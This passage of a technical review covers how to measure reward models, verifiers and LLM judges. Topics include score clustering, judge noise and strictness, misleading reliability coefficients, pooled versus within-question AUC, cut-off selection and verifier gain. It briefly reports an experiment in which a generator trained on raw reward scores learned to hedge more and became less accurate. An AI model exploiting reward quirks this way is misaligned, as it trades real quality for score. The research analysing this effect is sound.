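To estimate which scores belong together, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times on each answer, each time using dropout to switch off a random 2% of the values inside the network. The spread of the four results indicates how uncertain the score is. They use the scores and their uncertainties to calculate the probability that two answers' scores really differ by less than a chosen amount. They put answers in the same cluster only if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold for every pair. Each answer's new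 reward is the rank of its cluster (1, 2, 3 and so on).

For Skywork V1, the chosen amount was 10 points and the required probability was 80%. Suppose two answers score 12 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 3. Their difference has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so the probability that they differ by less than 10 points is 92%, and they can share a cluster. If the first answer scored 20 instead, the probability would be 32%, and they could not share a cluster.

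Clustering can't fix a wrong ranking. In the Wimbledon example, Farah's score is within 3 points of both wrong answers, so he would probably end up in their cluster.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, described in the second section, also tests for unwanted spread. One of its 102 prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives red 8, green 7, blue 6 and the wrong answer brown 5. Every correct answer outscores brown, so the model gets credit for the order. It gets no credit for the margin, because the lowest correct answer beats brown by only 1 point, while the correct answers differ by up to 2. If brown scored 3, the model would get credit for both. Malik and colleagues chose this rule so that the incentive to be correct would be stronger than the incentive to favor one correct answer over the others. Because the rule compares two gaps under the same reward model, it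 works on any scale. It is more lenient than specificity, since correct answers can differ a good deal as long as the gap between them and the wrong answers is larger.

Skywork V1 had the order right on 99% of the prompts in this subset but a sufficient margin on only 52%. Clustering raised the specificity of all four reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested, but it lowered their discriminative ability and their scores on the benchmark:

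| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Benchmark's Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% → 97% | 42% → 53% | 80 → 70 |
| Skywork V2 | 98% → 96% | 45% → 50% | 71 → 57 |
| GRM | 97% → 83% | 41% → 79% | 68 → 45 |
| ArmoRM | 93% → 85% | 35% → 56% | 49 → 44 |

The Ties score falls so far because the reward model fails the order test for a whole prompt if even one wrong answer lands in the same cluster as a correct one.

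Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how it affects training. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, only one answer followed the instructions. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A generator trained on the raw scores improved at first, then hedged more and more and became less accurate. After 112 training steps, its reply to a riddle began "You could be a Casino possibly". A generator trained on clustered scores had settled on "I am a Casino" by step 64.

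They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four real reward models, two training settings and three tests, for a total of 24 comparisons. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and worse by that much in none. With GRM and the looser setting, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 45.9% with clustering and 39.5% without. But the generator had scored 47.2% before training, so clustering mostly prevented damage in that case. One standard deviation is also a weak criterion, since each result averages only three runs. With Skywork V2 and the stricter setting, clustering lowered the MATH average from 51.6% to 33.4%, but this drop doesn't count as worse because one failed run made the standard deviation 28 points.

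These results fit the theorem on reward variance. Reward variance is the sum of the three parts in the formula above, and any of them can make the training objective steep. Only the part that comes from real differences in quality steers the generator toward better answers. When the other parts are large, a reward model can have high variance and low accuracy, as RM-Gemma-2B does.

Group relative policy optimization divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. This corrects for scores that are merely compressed, but it also magnifies trivial differences. If all eight answers in a group are correct and their scores differ by a hundredth of a point, the division makes those differences as large as the ones in a group with both correct and incorrect answers. Such groups are common on questions that the generator nearly always solves.

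Whether a spread in scores is a problem depends on which answers count as equally good. If answers are labeled only for correctness, a clear proof and a muddled but correct one belong to the same group. A developer who cares about clarity would want the two proofs to score differently, but would need clarity labels to check whether the evaluator measures clarity.

### Noise in judges

Reward models usually give the same answer the same score every time, but language-model judges often don't. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times on a ten-point scale. Differences between tasks accounted for 55.3% of the variance in the scores, and repeated scoring of the same answers for the other 44.7%. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a margin of error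 of ±1.2 points. For the difference between two single scores, the margin is about ±1.7, so an answer scored 8 could easily outscore one scored 9 if both were scored again.

The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in single scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures are low partly because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little real difference to detect.

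Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of the noise but not all. In a separate test, the judges compared the two answers directly, and Yagubyan counted how often a verdict differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The answers appeared in random order, so some of these reversals may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

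Repetition makes a judge's scores more stable but can't correct its consistent errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays three times each, using the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national secondary school exam. The variance came from these sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
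| Differences in how strict the judges were overall | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Repeated scoring | 7.8% |

Averaging more scores from the same judge reduces only the last part of the variance. The judges' strictness and their individual opinions of an essay together account for four times as much.

### Strictness and compression

Sunkavalli, who fixed the main analyses before collecting any data, found that the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points higher than human graders on average and the strictest scored them 189 points lower, a range of 219 points. Yet the correlations between the judges' scores and the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 189 points from every essay's score changes neither the correlation nor the AUC, but it can greatly change how many essays reach a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56%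 of all essays passed with human graders but failed with one strict judge.

Compression is harder to establish. Sunkavalli's judges scored the bottom fifth of the essays 62 points higher than the human graders did, and the top fifth 216 points lower. The judges seem to have avoided both ends of the scale, but errors in the human scores would create the same pattern. Some essays are in the bottom fifth because a human grader was too harsh, and even a perfect judge would score those higher.

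To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two people had graded independently, sorting the essays by one person's grades and comparing the judges' scores with the other's. All 11 judges tested showed compression in two of the sets. It was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. The analysis was exploratory and its results were mixed, so developers need to check for compression on their own task. Adding a constant to every score won't fix it, because the error depends on the quality of the answer.

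A quick check is to see which grades the judge uses and compare the standard deviation of its grades with that of human grades for the same answers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that on a five-point scale one judge may use all five grades and another only three. They fit a statistical model that infers each answer's underlying quality from its grades, so that judges with different grading habits can be compared.

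Rounding makes the problem worse. *TrustJudge* reports that when Llama-3.1-70B graded answers from 1 to 5, its grades conflicted with its own direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs. These conflicts include pairs where the judge gave both answers the same grade but preferred one when comparing them directly. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, cut the conflicts to 14.9%.

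### Why reliability coefficients can mislead

Researchers now evaluate judges with reliability coefficients, which psychologists have long used for tests and graders. Most of these coefficients divide the variance from real differences between answers by the total variance, so they depend on how much the answers differ. Yagubyan's noise variance was 0.36 and the variance between tasks was about 0.44, which gives a reliability of 0.55. With the same noise but a standard deviation of 2 points between tasks, the reliability would have been 4/4.36, or 0.92.

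Some coefficients may reveal almost nothing about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested one called KR-20, which measures whether the items on a yes/no checklist tend to agree. For $K$ items with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is approximately

$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Zhu wrote short science answers and paired each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain, so the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims were present and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Since a perfect judge would also have had a KR-20 of about 0.52, that value doesn't show that the judge was mediocre.

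KR-20 is low because the checklist items were only weakly correlated (0.098 on average), which is a result of how Zhu built the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer was equally likely to contain any given claim, and 0.68 when the answers differed widely in how many claims they contained. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers also became more varied, KR-20 barely changed, from 0.451 to 0.457.

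The close match in KR-20 between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the judge's errors clustered within certain answers and questions, which raised KR-20 again, because repeating the same mistake can make a judge look more consistent.

Zhu makes a similar objection to Choi and colleagues, who treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model isn't capable of judging. Their coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ, so a capable judge could fall below 0.7 on a set of similar answers. Their study varies the wording of the judge's instructions, which helps to isolate the judge's contribution, but the coefficient should still be reported with the spread of the answers.

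For a developer with repeated scores, noise measured in points is easier to interpret than a ratio, because it doesn't automatically shrink when the answers are more varied. A developer who also has labels can describe the judge's errors more directly. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so its errors were almost all lenient, which KR-20 didn't show.

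## Compare answers to the same question separately from answers to different questions

A question's offset is the part of the score that all answers to it share. Offsets widen the spread of scores when a dataset contains more than one question. If they are unrelated to correctness, they hide how well the evaluator ranks answers. If they are higher for easier questions, they can make an evaluator look good even when it can't rank two answers to the same question.

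### Offsets that hide a real ability

Suppose a reward model's score has three parts: 1 point if the answer is correct, a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an offset shared by all answers to the same question. The offsets are normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 2, and half of the answers to each question are correct.

Between two answers to the same question, the offset cancels. The correct answer's score minus the incorrect one's has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, so the correct answer scores higher with probability $\Phi(1/0.71)$, which is 92%. In the pooled data, the offset stays. The scores of correct answers have a variance of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, as do those of incorrect answers, but the two means are still only 1 point apart. The formulas for normal scores from the second section then give:

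| | Answers to one question | All questions pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within each group | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| D-prime | 2 | 0.49 |
| AUC | 92% | 63% |
| Overlap | 32% | 81% |
| Best cut-off accuracy | 84% | 60% |

Reaching 84% accuracy requires a separate cut-off for each question. A developer who applies one cut-off to all questions gets 60% accuracy from a reward model that scores 92% on a benchmark of same-question pairs. Smaller offsets reduce accuracy less. If their standard deviation were 0.5, the pooled AUC would be 84% and the best accuracy with a single cut-off would be 76%.

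Training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt does not prevent such offsets, because they cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. Sun and colleagues question the usual practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt, and argue that comparisons across prompts can train better reward models. Such comparisons would also constrain the offsets, because a difference between two prompts' offsets would affect the training loss.

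In the previous section's experiment on reward variance, the standard deviation of ArmoRM's scores was about 1.7 times as large between prompts as within them. Some of the variation between prompts may reflect real differences in quality, since the generator probably answered some prompts better than others.

Verifiers trained on correctness labels have less freedom to shift all their scores for a question up or down. If a verifier scored every answer to a question near 1, its training loss would be high whenever some of those answers were wrong. But training still favors shifts that match the question's difficulty. Suppose a generator solves 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and the verifier can tell easy questions from hard ones but can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. The verifier then minimizes its loss by scoring every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer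 to a hard one 0.1.

### Offsets that imitate an ability

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A coding agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's success rate has an AUC of 0.90 across all twenty attempts. Within each task its AUC is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

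Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUC into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of all correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUC on those pairs, and $A_{\text{between}}$ is the AUC on the rest. The two coding tasks give 100 pairs. The 18 pairs within a task are all ties, which each count as half, and the predictor gets 81 of the other 82 right. The pooled AUC is therefore (9 + 81)/100.

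As the number of questions grows, $w$ shrinks quickly. For 500 equally hard questions it is 1/500, and it is lower if the generator always solves some questions and never solves others, because those questions have no same-question pairs. In one of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' datasets, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, $w$ was 0.07%. Raising the within-task AUC from 0.5 to 1 in that dataset, with the other pairs unchanged, would add only 0.0003 to the pooled AUC. If a dataset has only one answer per question, it has no same-question pairs, so $w$ is 0.

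A score that reflects only the difficulty of each question can have a high pooled AUC. Bulut took 192,315 mathematics solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. This score ignores the solution being judged, yet its pooled AUC was 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that uses a model's internal activations after four tokens to predict whether its solution will be correct. The probe's pooled AUC was 0.849, but on the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions, its within-problem AUC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

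Other scores separate correct from incorrect answers nearly as well within a question as they do when all questions are pooled. Iyengar examined a verifier that reads coding agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified, with 22 attempts at each of 492 tasks. The AUC was 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks. A task's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with how often the agent solved it, so the verifier tracked difficulty, but it could also distinguish good from bad patches for the same task. By contrast, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, scored answers by the generator's own certainty, measured as the gap between its most likely and twentieth most likely next token. The AUC was 0.799 pooled but only 0.583 on pairs of answers to the same question. The two pooled figures are almost the same, even though the verifier is much better at distinguishing between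 answers to the same question.

### A judge that tracks prompts better than answers

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much answer quality is lost because of this difference when a judge picks the best of four answers. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and each answer had a reference quality score. GPT-5 graded the answers one at a time from 0 to 100.

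Across all 20,000 answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Much of the agreement was therefore about which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help choose among the four answers to one prompt.

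Picking the answer the judge graded highest achieved 21.0% of the quality gain possible from always picking the best answer instead of a random one. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge gave two answers to the same prompt the same grade in 67% of pairs, and answers tied for the top grade in 99% of prompts, so the final choice was usually random among the top-graded answers. Landesberg attributes the ties to the judge using only about 20 different grades. The number of grades probably matters less than how often the judge gave most answers to a prompt the same grade, because in a simulation with the same amount of noise, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels lowered the recovered gain only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

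When the judge compared two answers directly, it could distinguish some that it had graded equally. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain from choosing the better answer rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures somewhat overstate the judge's ability because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The 3,662 pairs that had tied grades but different reference scores are more informative. In direct comparison, the judge chose an answer in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

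Direct comparison was less successful for choosing among four answers. When Landesberg combined the comparisons available for 3,741 prompts, the recovered gain rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of those prompts had all six possible comparisons. In smaller tests with all six, comparisons recovered less than single grades did, 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. They also used about twice as many tokens. But GPT-5's 79.8% with single grades is far above the 21.0% in the main study, so the small tests can't be representative of that study, and we still don't know whether comparisons help in best-of-four.

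Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and it exaggerated how good the judges were at choosing answers. But it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovered gain, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. In this sample, the overall correlation was a fair guide to which judge was best, though five judges are too few to rely on that result.

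Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function, which can't reorder the answers, raised the overall correlation by 23% on average, but the recovered gain fell by 0.3 percentage points.

On a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, a smaller difference. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems, so recognizing the easy problems could raise a judge's overall correlation less. The recovered gain was still only 30%.

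### How to compute both versions

The labelled scores described in the third section are enough to calculate both the pooled and the within-question AUC, as long as each question has several answers. The fourth section showed how to calculate the pooled AUC. The within-question AUC is the average of $A_q$, the AUC computed separately for each question $q$ that has both correct and incorrect answers.

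The average depends on how the questions are weighted. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each one by its number of correct–incorrect pairs:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_q n_q^+ n_q^-\, A_q}{\sum_q n_q^+ n_q^-}$$

where $n_q^+$ and $n_q^-$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers to question $q$. Zhou and colleagues' main analysis gives every question the same weight. Suppose one question has 8 correct and 8 incorrect answers and an AUC of 0.9, and another has 15 correct answers, 1 incorrect answer and an AUC of 0.6. The first has 64 pairs and the second 15, so weighting by pairs gives 0.84, while equal weights give 0.75.

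Weighting questions equally is closer to what users experience if each asks one question, but it adds noise because a question with one incorrect answer counts as much as a question with eight. For the certainty score above, Zhou and colleagues' within-question AUC was 0.615 with equal weights and 0.583 when weighted by pairs. A report should state which weighting it uses.

Questions with only correct or only incorrect answers have no within-question AUC, so they must be left out of that average. They still belong in the pooled AUC and in any test of a cut-off, because such questions will come up in use. The number left out is worth reporting. In the dataset with 500 coding tasks, only 203 had both successful and failed attempts, so the within-task AUC covered fewer than half of the tasks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also drops most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than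 90% of the answers are correct. This removes lucky guesses and very easy questions, but it narrows the result to questions of medium difficulty.

The AUC within a question needs no rescaling, because an offset doesn't change the order of the answers. A plot that combines many questions does need rescaled scores, but subtracting each question's average score can distort the comparison, because that average depends on the share of correct answers. If the quality gap is 1 and there is no noise, subtracting the average on an easy question with 90% correct answers puts the correct answers at 0.1 and the incorrect ones at −0.9. On a hard question with 10% correct answers, they land at 0.9 and −0.1. Correct answers to the easy question then end up close to incorrect answers to the hard one, although the evaluator separates correct from incorrect answers equally well on both questions.

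Subtracting the midpoint between the question's average correct and incorrect scores avoids this, and puts the two groups at 0.5 and −0.5 in both cases. This method needs several answers of each kind. With one of each, it shrinks the noise by 29% and makes the evaluator look better than it is, but with eight of each it shrinks the noise by only 3%. The midpoint can't be used on new answers, since finding it requires labels.

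*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* rescales each question's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This removes offsets but also stretches trivial differences. Scores that range from 0.50 to 0.51 on one question end up as spread out as scores that range from 0 to 10 on another. Iyengar instead estimates an offset for each task with a statistical model (a random intercept on the log-odds of the scores).

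It is useful to compare a pooled AUC with the AUC of a score based only on question difficulty, such as Bulut's, which is the share of the other answers to the same question that are correct. If the evaluator does no better than this baseline, its pooled AUC is not evidence that it can judge answers. The baseline should not be used within questions, because there it ranks every incorrect answer above every correct one. If 5 of 10 answers are correct, each correct answer has 4 correct ones among the other 9 and each incorrect answer has 5, so the baseline's AUC is 0.

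A developer who has only one answer per question can still compute the AUC separately for groups of questions of similar difficulty. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use a pooled AUC as its main result because its benchmark has four parts of unequal difficulty, and a score can get a high pooled AUC just by being higher on the easier parts.

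### Which version each use needs

The pooled version is the relevant one for a filter that applies one cut-off to all questions. Recognizing hard questions helps such a filter, because rejecting most answers to questions the generator usually gets wrong raises the share of accepted answers that are correct. But the filter also rejects correct answers to hard questions more often, which could leave a training set with mostly easy problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that 15 verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, while the share of incorrect answers they rejected had no consistent relation to difficulty.

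The pooled figure holds only for a similar mix of questions. The AUC of the predictor that scored 0.90 on the two coding tasks would drop to 0.5 if the agent found all tasks equally hard. Pooled error rates can also give bad forecasts. Iyengar used them to predict how much accuracy would improve on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, if each of 64 answers was checked with nine judge calls instead of one. The predicted gain was 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using each question's own error rates gave a prediction of 4.6.

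Best-of-N needs overlap measured within each question, because it only compares answers to the same question. Group relative policy optimization does too, because it subtracts the group's average score, which removes any offset shared by all answers to a question. Landesberg considers overall agreement an appropriate measure for comparing models by their average scores over many prompts.

Deciding how much computing power to use on each question depends instead on telling hard questions from easy ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs under a fixed token budget. They solved more tasks by using another model's success rates to choose which tasks to attempt than by stopping runs that seemed likely to fail. Stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and the monitors they tested had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run.

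Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of information in one system. It used the generator's certainty early in its answers, which mostly reflects difficulty, to set how many answers to generate for each question. It used certainty near the end, where the weaker signal about correctness is concentrated, to weight each answer's vote. The system was 79.5% accurate and generated 82% fewer tokens than an unweighted vote among 256 answers to every question, which was 78.7% accurate. The reduction in tokens came from adjusting the number of answers, and the benefit of weighting the votes varied from model to model.

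## Set a cut-off when the distributions overlap

If the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers overlap, a filter with one cut-off will accept some incorrect answers or reject some correct ones. The best cut-off depends on the two distributions, how often the generator is right, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### How the base rate changes precision

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. Then a share $\pi \cdot \text{TPR}$ of all answers is both correct and accepted, and a share $(1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$ is incorrect and accepted. Bayes' rule gives

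$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

Take the evaluator from the second section with normal scores and a pairwise accuracy of 90%. With the cut-off midway between the two means, its TPR is about 82% and its FPR about 18%. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts:

| Base rate | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Precision |
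|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 736 | 18 | 98% |
| 50% | 409 | 91 | 82% |
| 10% | 82 | 164 | 33% |

When one answer in ten is correct, two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the evaluator and the cut-off are the same in every row. Passing the cut-off multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, here about 4.5. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2.

### Weigh the two errors

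Suppose accepting an incorrect answer costs $C_a$ and rejecting a correct one costs $C_r$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, accepting it costs $(1-p)\,C_a$ on average and rejecting it costs $p\,C_r$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_r}.$$

If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the filter should accept only answers with more than an 80% chance of being correct. For a calibrated verifier, the cut-off is a score of 0.8.

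For other evaluators, $p$ has to come from the base rate and the two score densities. In the normal model, with the means at $d/2$ and $-d/2$, the density for correct answers at score $x$ is $e^{dx}$ times the density for incorrect ones. The best cut-off is then

$$c = \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_a}{C_r}\right).$$

If half of the answers are correct and both errors cost the same, this gives the midpoint, 0. If one answer in ten is correct, it gives 1.21 standard deviations above the midpoint. For the same evaluator and 1,000 answers, 100 of them correct:

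| Cut-off | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 164 | 33% |
| 1 | 46 | 25 | 64% |
| 1.21 | 38 | 15 | 71% |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 89% |

A cut-off of 1.21 makes the fewest errors, 77 compared with 182 at the midpoint, but rejecting every answer would make only 100 errors. When the distributions overlap this much and so few answers are correct, a filter can have high precision only if it rejects most of the correct answers.

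Without the normal model, a developer can try every cut-off on labelled answers and pick the one with the lowest total cost. In the fourth section's ten-answer example, cut-offs of 0.75, 0.55 and 0.40 all had a J of 0.6. If accepting a wrong answer costs 3 and rejecting a right one costs 1, their total costs are 2, 4 and 6, so 0.75 is best. If the two costs are swapped, the totals are 6, 4 and 2, so 0.40 is best. When the labelled sample has a different base rate from the answers the filter will face, the developer should instead minimize $\pi\,C_r(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,C_a\,\text{FPR}$, where $\pi$ is the share of correct answers expected in use.

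An evaluator whose scores separate correct from incorrect answers well can still misjudge many of them at a default cut-off. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for given options instead of writing text. Each arithmetic problem came with three candidate answers, and in half of the cases all three were wrong. Jev's scores for the candidates had an AUC of 0.985, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it judged all three candidates correctly in only 88 of 200 cases, often because several scored above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.74, chosen on 20 separate problems, raised this to 176 of 200.

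The new cut-off was specific to the task. For three other kinds of problem, Zhong and colleagues arrived at cut-offs between 0.66 and 0.80. On time calculations, the number of fully correct cases rose only from 110 to 124 out of 160. The cut-off may also need to change with the generator (see the third section).

### Overall accuracy can hide a high false positive rate

As the first section showed, an evaluator that accepts every wrong answer can still have high accuracy if most answers are correct. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge two models' answers to AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. GPT-4o saw each final answer without the reasoning behind it.

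| | Answers by Polaris-4B | Answers by Nemotron-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Judge's accuracy | 73.0% | 59.2% |
| Correct answers accepted (TPR) | 85.1% | 60.8% |
| Incorrect answers rejected (1 − FPR) | 34.4% | 58.3% |

The judge looks much better on Polaris-4B's answers, but it identified only 34.4% of the wrong ones, an FPR of 65.6%. Accepting every answer would have been more accurate, at 75.4%. Liang and colleagues explain that a stronger generator makes fewer mistakes for the judge to miss, so the high FPR has little effect on accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the last two rows, is about 60% for both generators.

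They also tested their own verifier, which compares the generator's internal activations with those from past successes and failures. On Polaris-4B's answers, its accuracy was 77.7%, less than 5 points above the judge's, but it rejected 70.1% of the wrong answers. Bayes' rule gives it a precision of about 89%, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which equals $(1+J)/2$ and doesn't depend on the base rate. In one of their examples, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations:

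| | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 0.49 |

Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different language models break the rules. If two models' true violation rates differ by 10 points, the rates a judge measures differ by $J$ times that amount, which is 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B. In 75% of 100,000 such simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy.

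For a filter, though, the choice between A and B depends on how bad each kind of error is. A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing by $J$ means weighting a missed violation relative to a false alarm by the ratio of non-violations to violations. Here that makes one missed violation as bad as 11 false alarms, which may not be what the developer wants.

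### Verifier gain

High precision, like high accuracy, may be the generator's doing, since a verifier that accepts everything has a precision equal to the base rate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore define verifier gain as precision minus the generator's accuracy. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \pi = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

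where the denominator is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. In the AIME example, GPT-4o's $J$ was about 0.19 for both generators. But its gain was about 9 points on the weaker one's answers and 4.5 on the stronger one's, which left less room for improvement.

The gain is meant to predict how much rejection sampling helps, in which the generator keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tried this with all 144 pairings of 12 generators and 12 verifiers, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Gains calculated from a single round of verification predicted the real improvement well, and the predictions were better for ten attempts than for three.

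The full study by Lu and colleagues covers 37 models and nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in a different family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions more closely resembled their own. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward familiar reasoning, but similar models may also make the same mistakes.

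Training Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but more useful as verifiers for other model families. Self-checking brought only small gains, probably in part because newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

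Gains were also larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it. A verifier's accuracy did not reliably predict how large a gain it produced.

A verifier's ability to recognize easy questions can inflate verifier gain, as it can a pooled AUC. In the previous section's example, one coding task was solved in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. A verifier that accepts every attempt at the easy task and a random tenth of those at the hard one has a pooled precision of 83%, a gain of 33 points over the generator's 50%. But rejection sampling would still select a random attempt at each task, so accuracy would stay at 50%. A developer with several answers per question can avoid this problem by computing precision for each question and averaging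 the results.

### When abstaining raises accuracy

When its confidence is low, a system can decline to answer instead of trying again. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) work out when declining helps. Their system generates 16 lines of reasoning for each question and scores each with a reward model or another evaluator. Each line counts as a vote for its final answer, with a weight that grows exponentially with its score. The system's confidence is the winning answer's share of the total weight, and it answers only if this share exceeds a cut-off $\lambda$.

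Let $p$ be the accuracy of the winning answers without any abstention. The separability gap $\Delta(\lambda)$ is the share of correct winners whose confidence exceeds $\lambda$ minus the share of incorrect winners whose confidence does. This is Youden's J, applied to confidence. If $Y(\lambda)$ is the share of questions the system answers, the theorem can be written as

$$\text{accuracy when answering} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta(\lambda)}{Y(\lambda)}.$$

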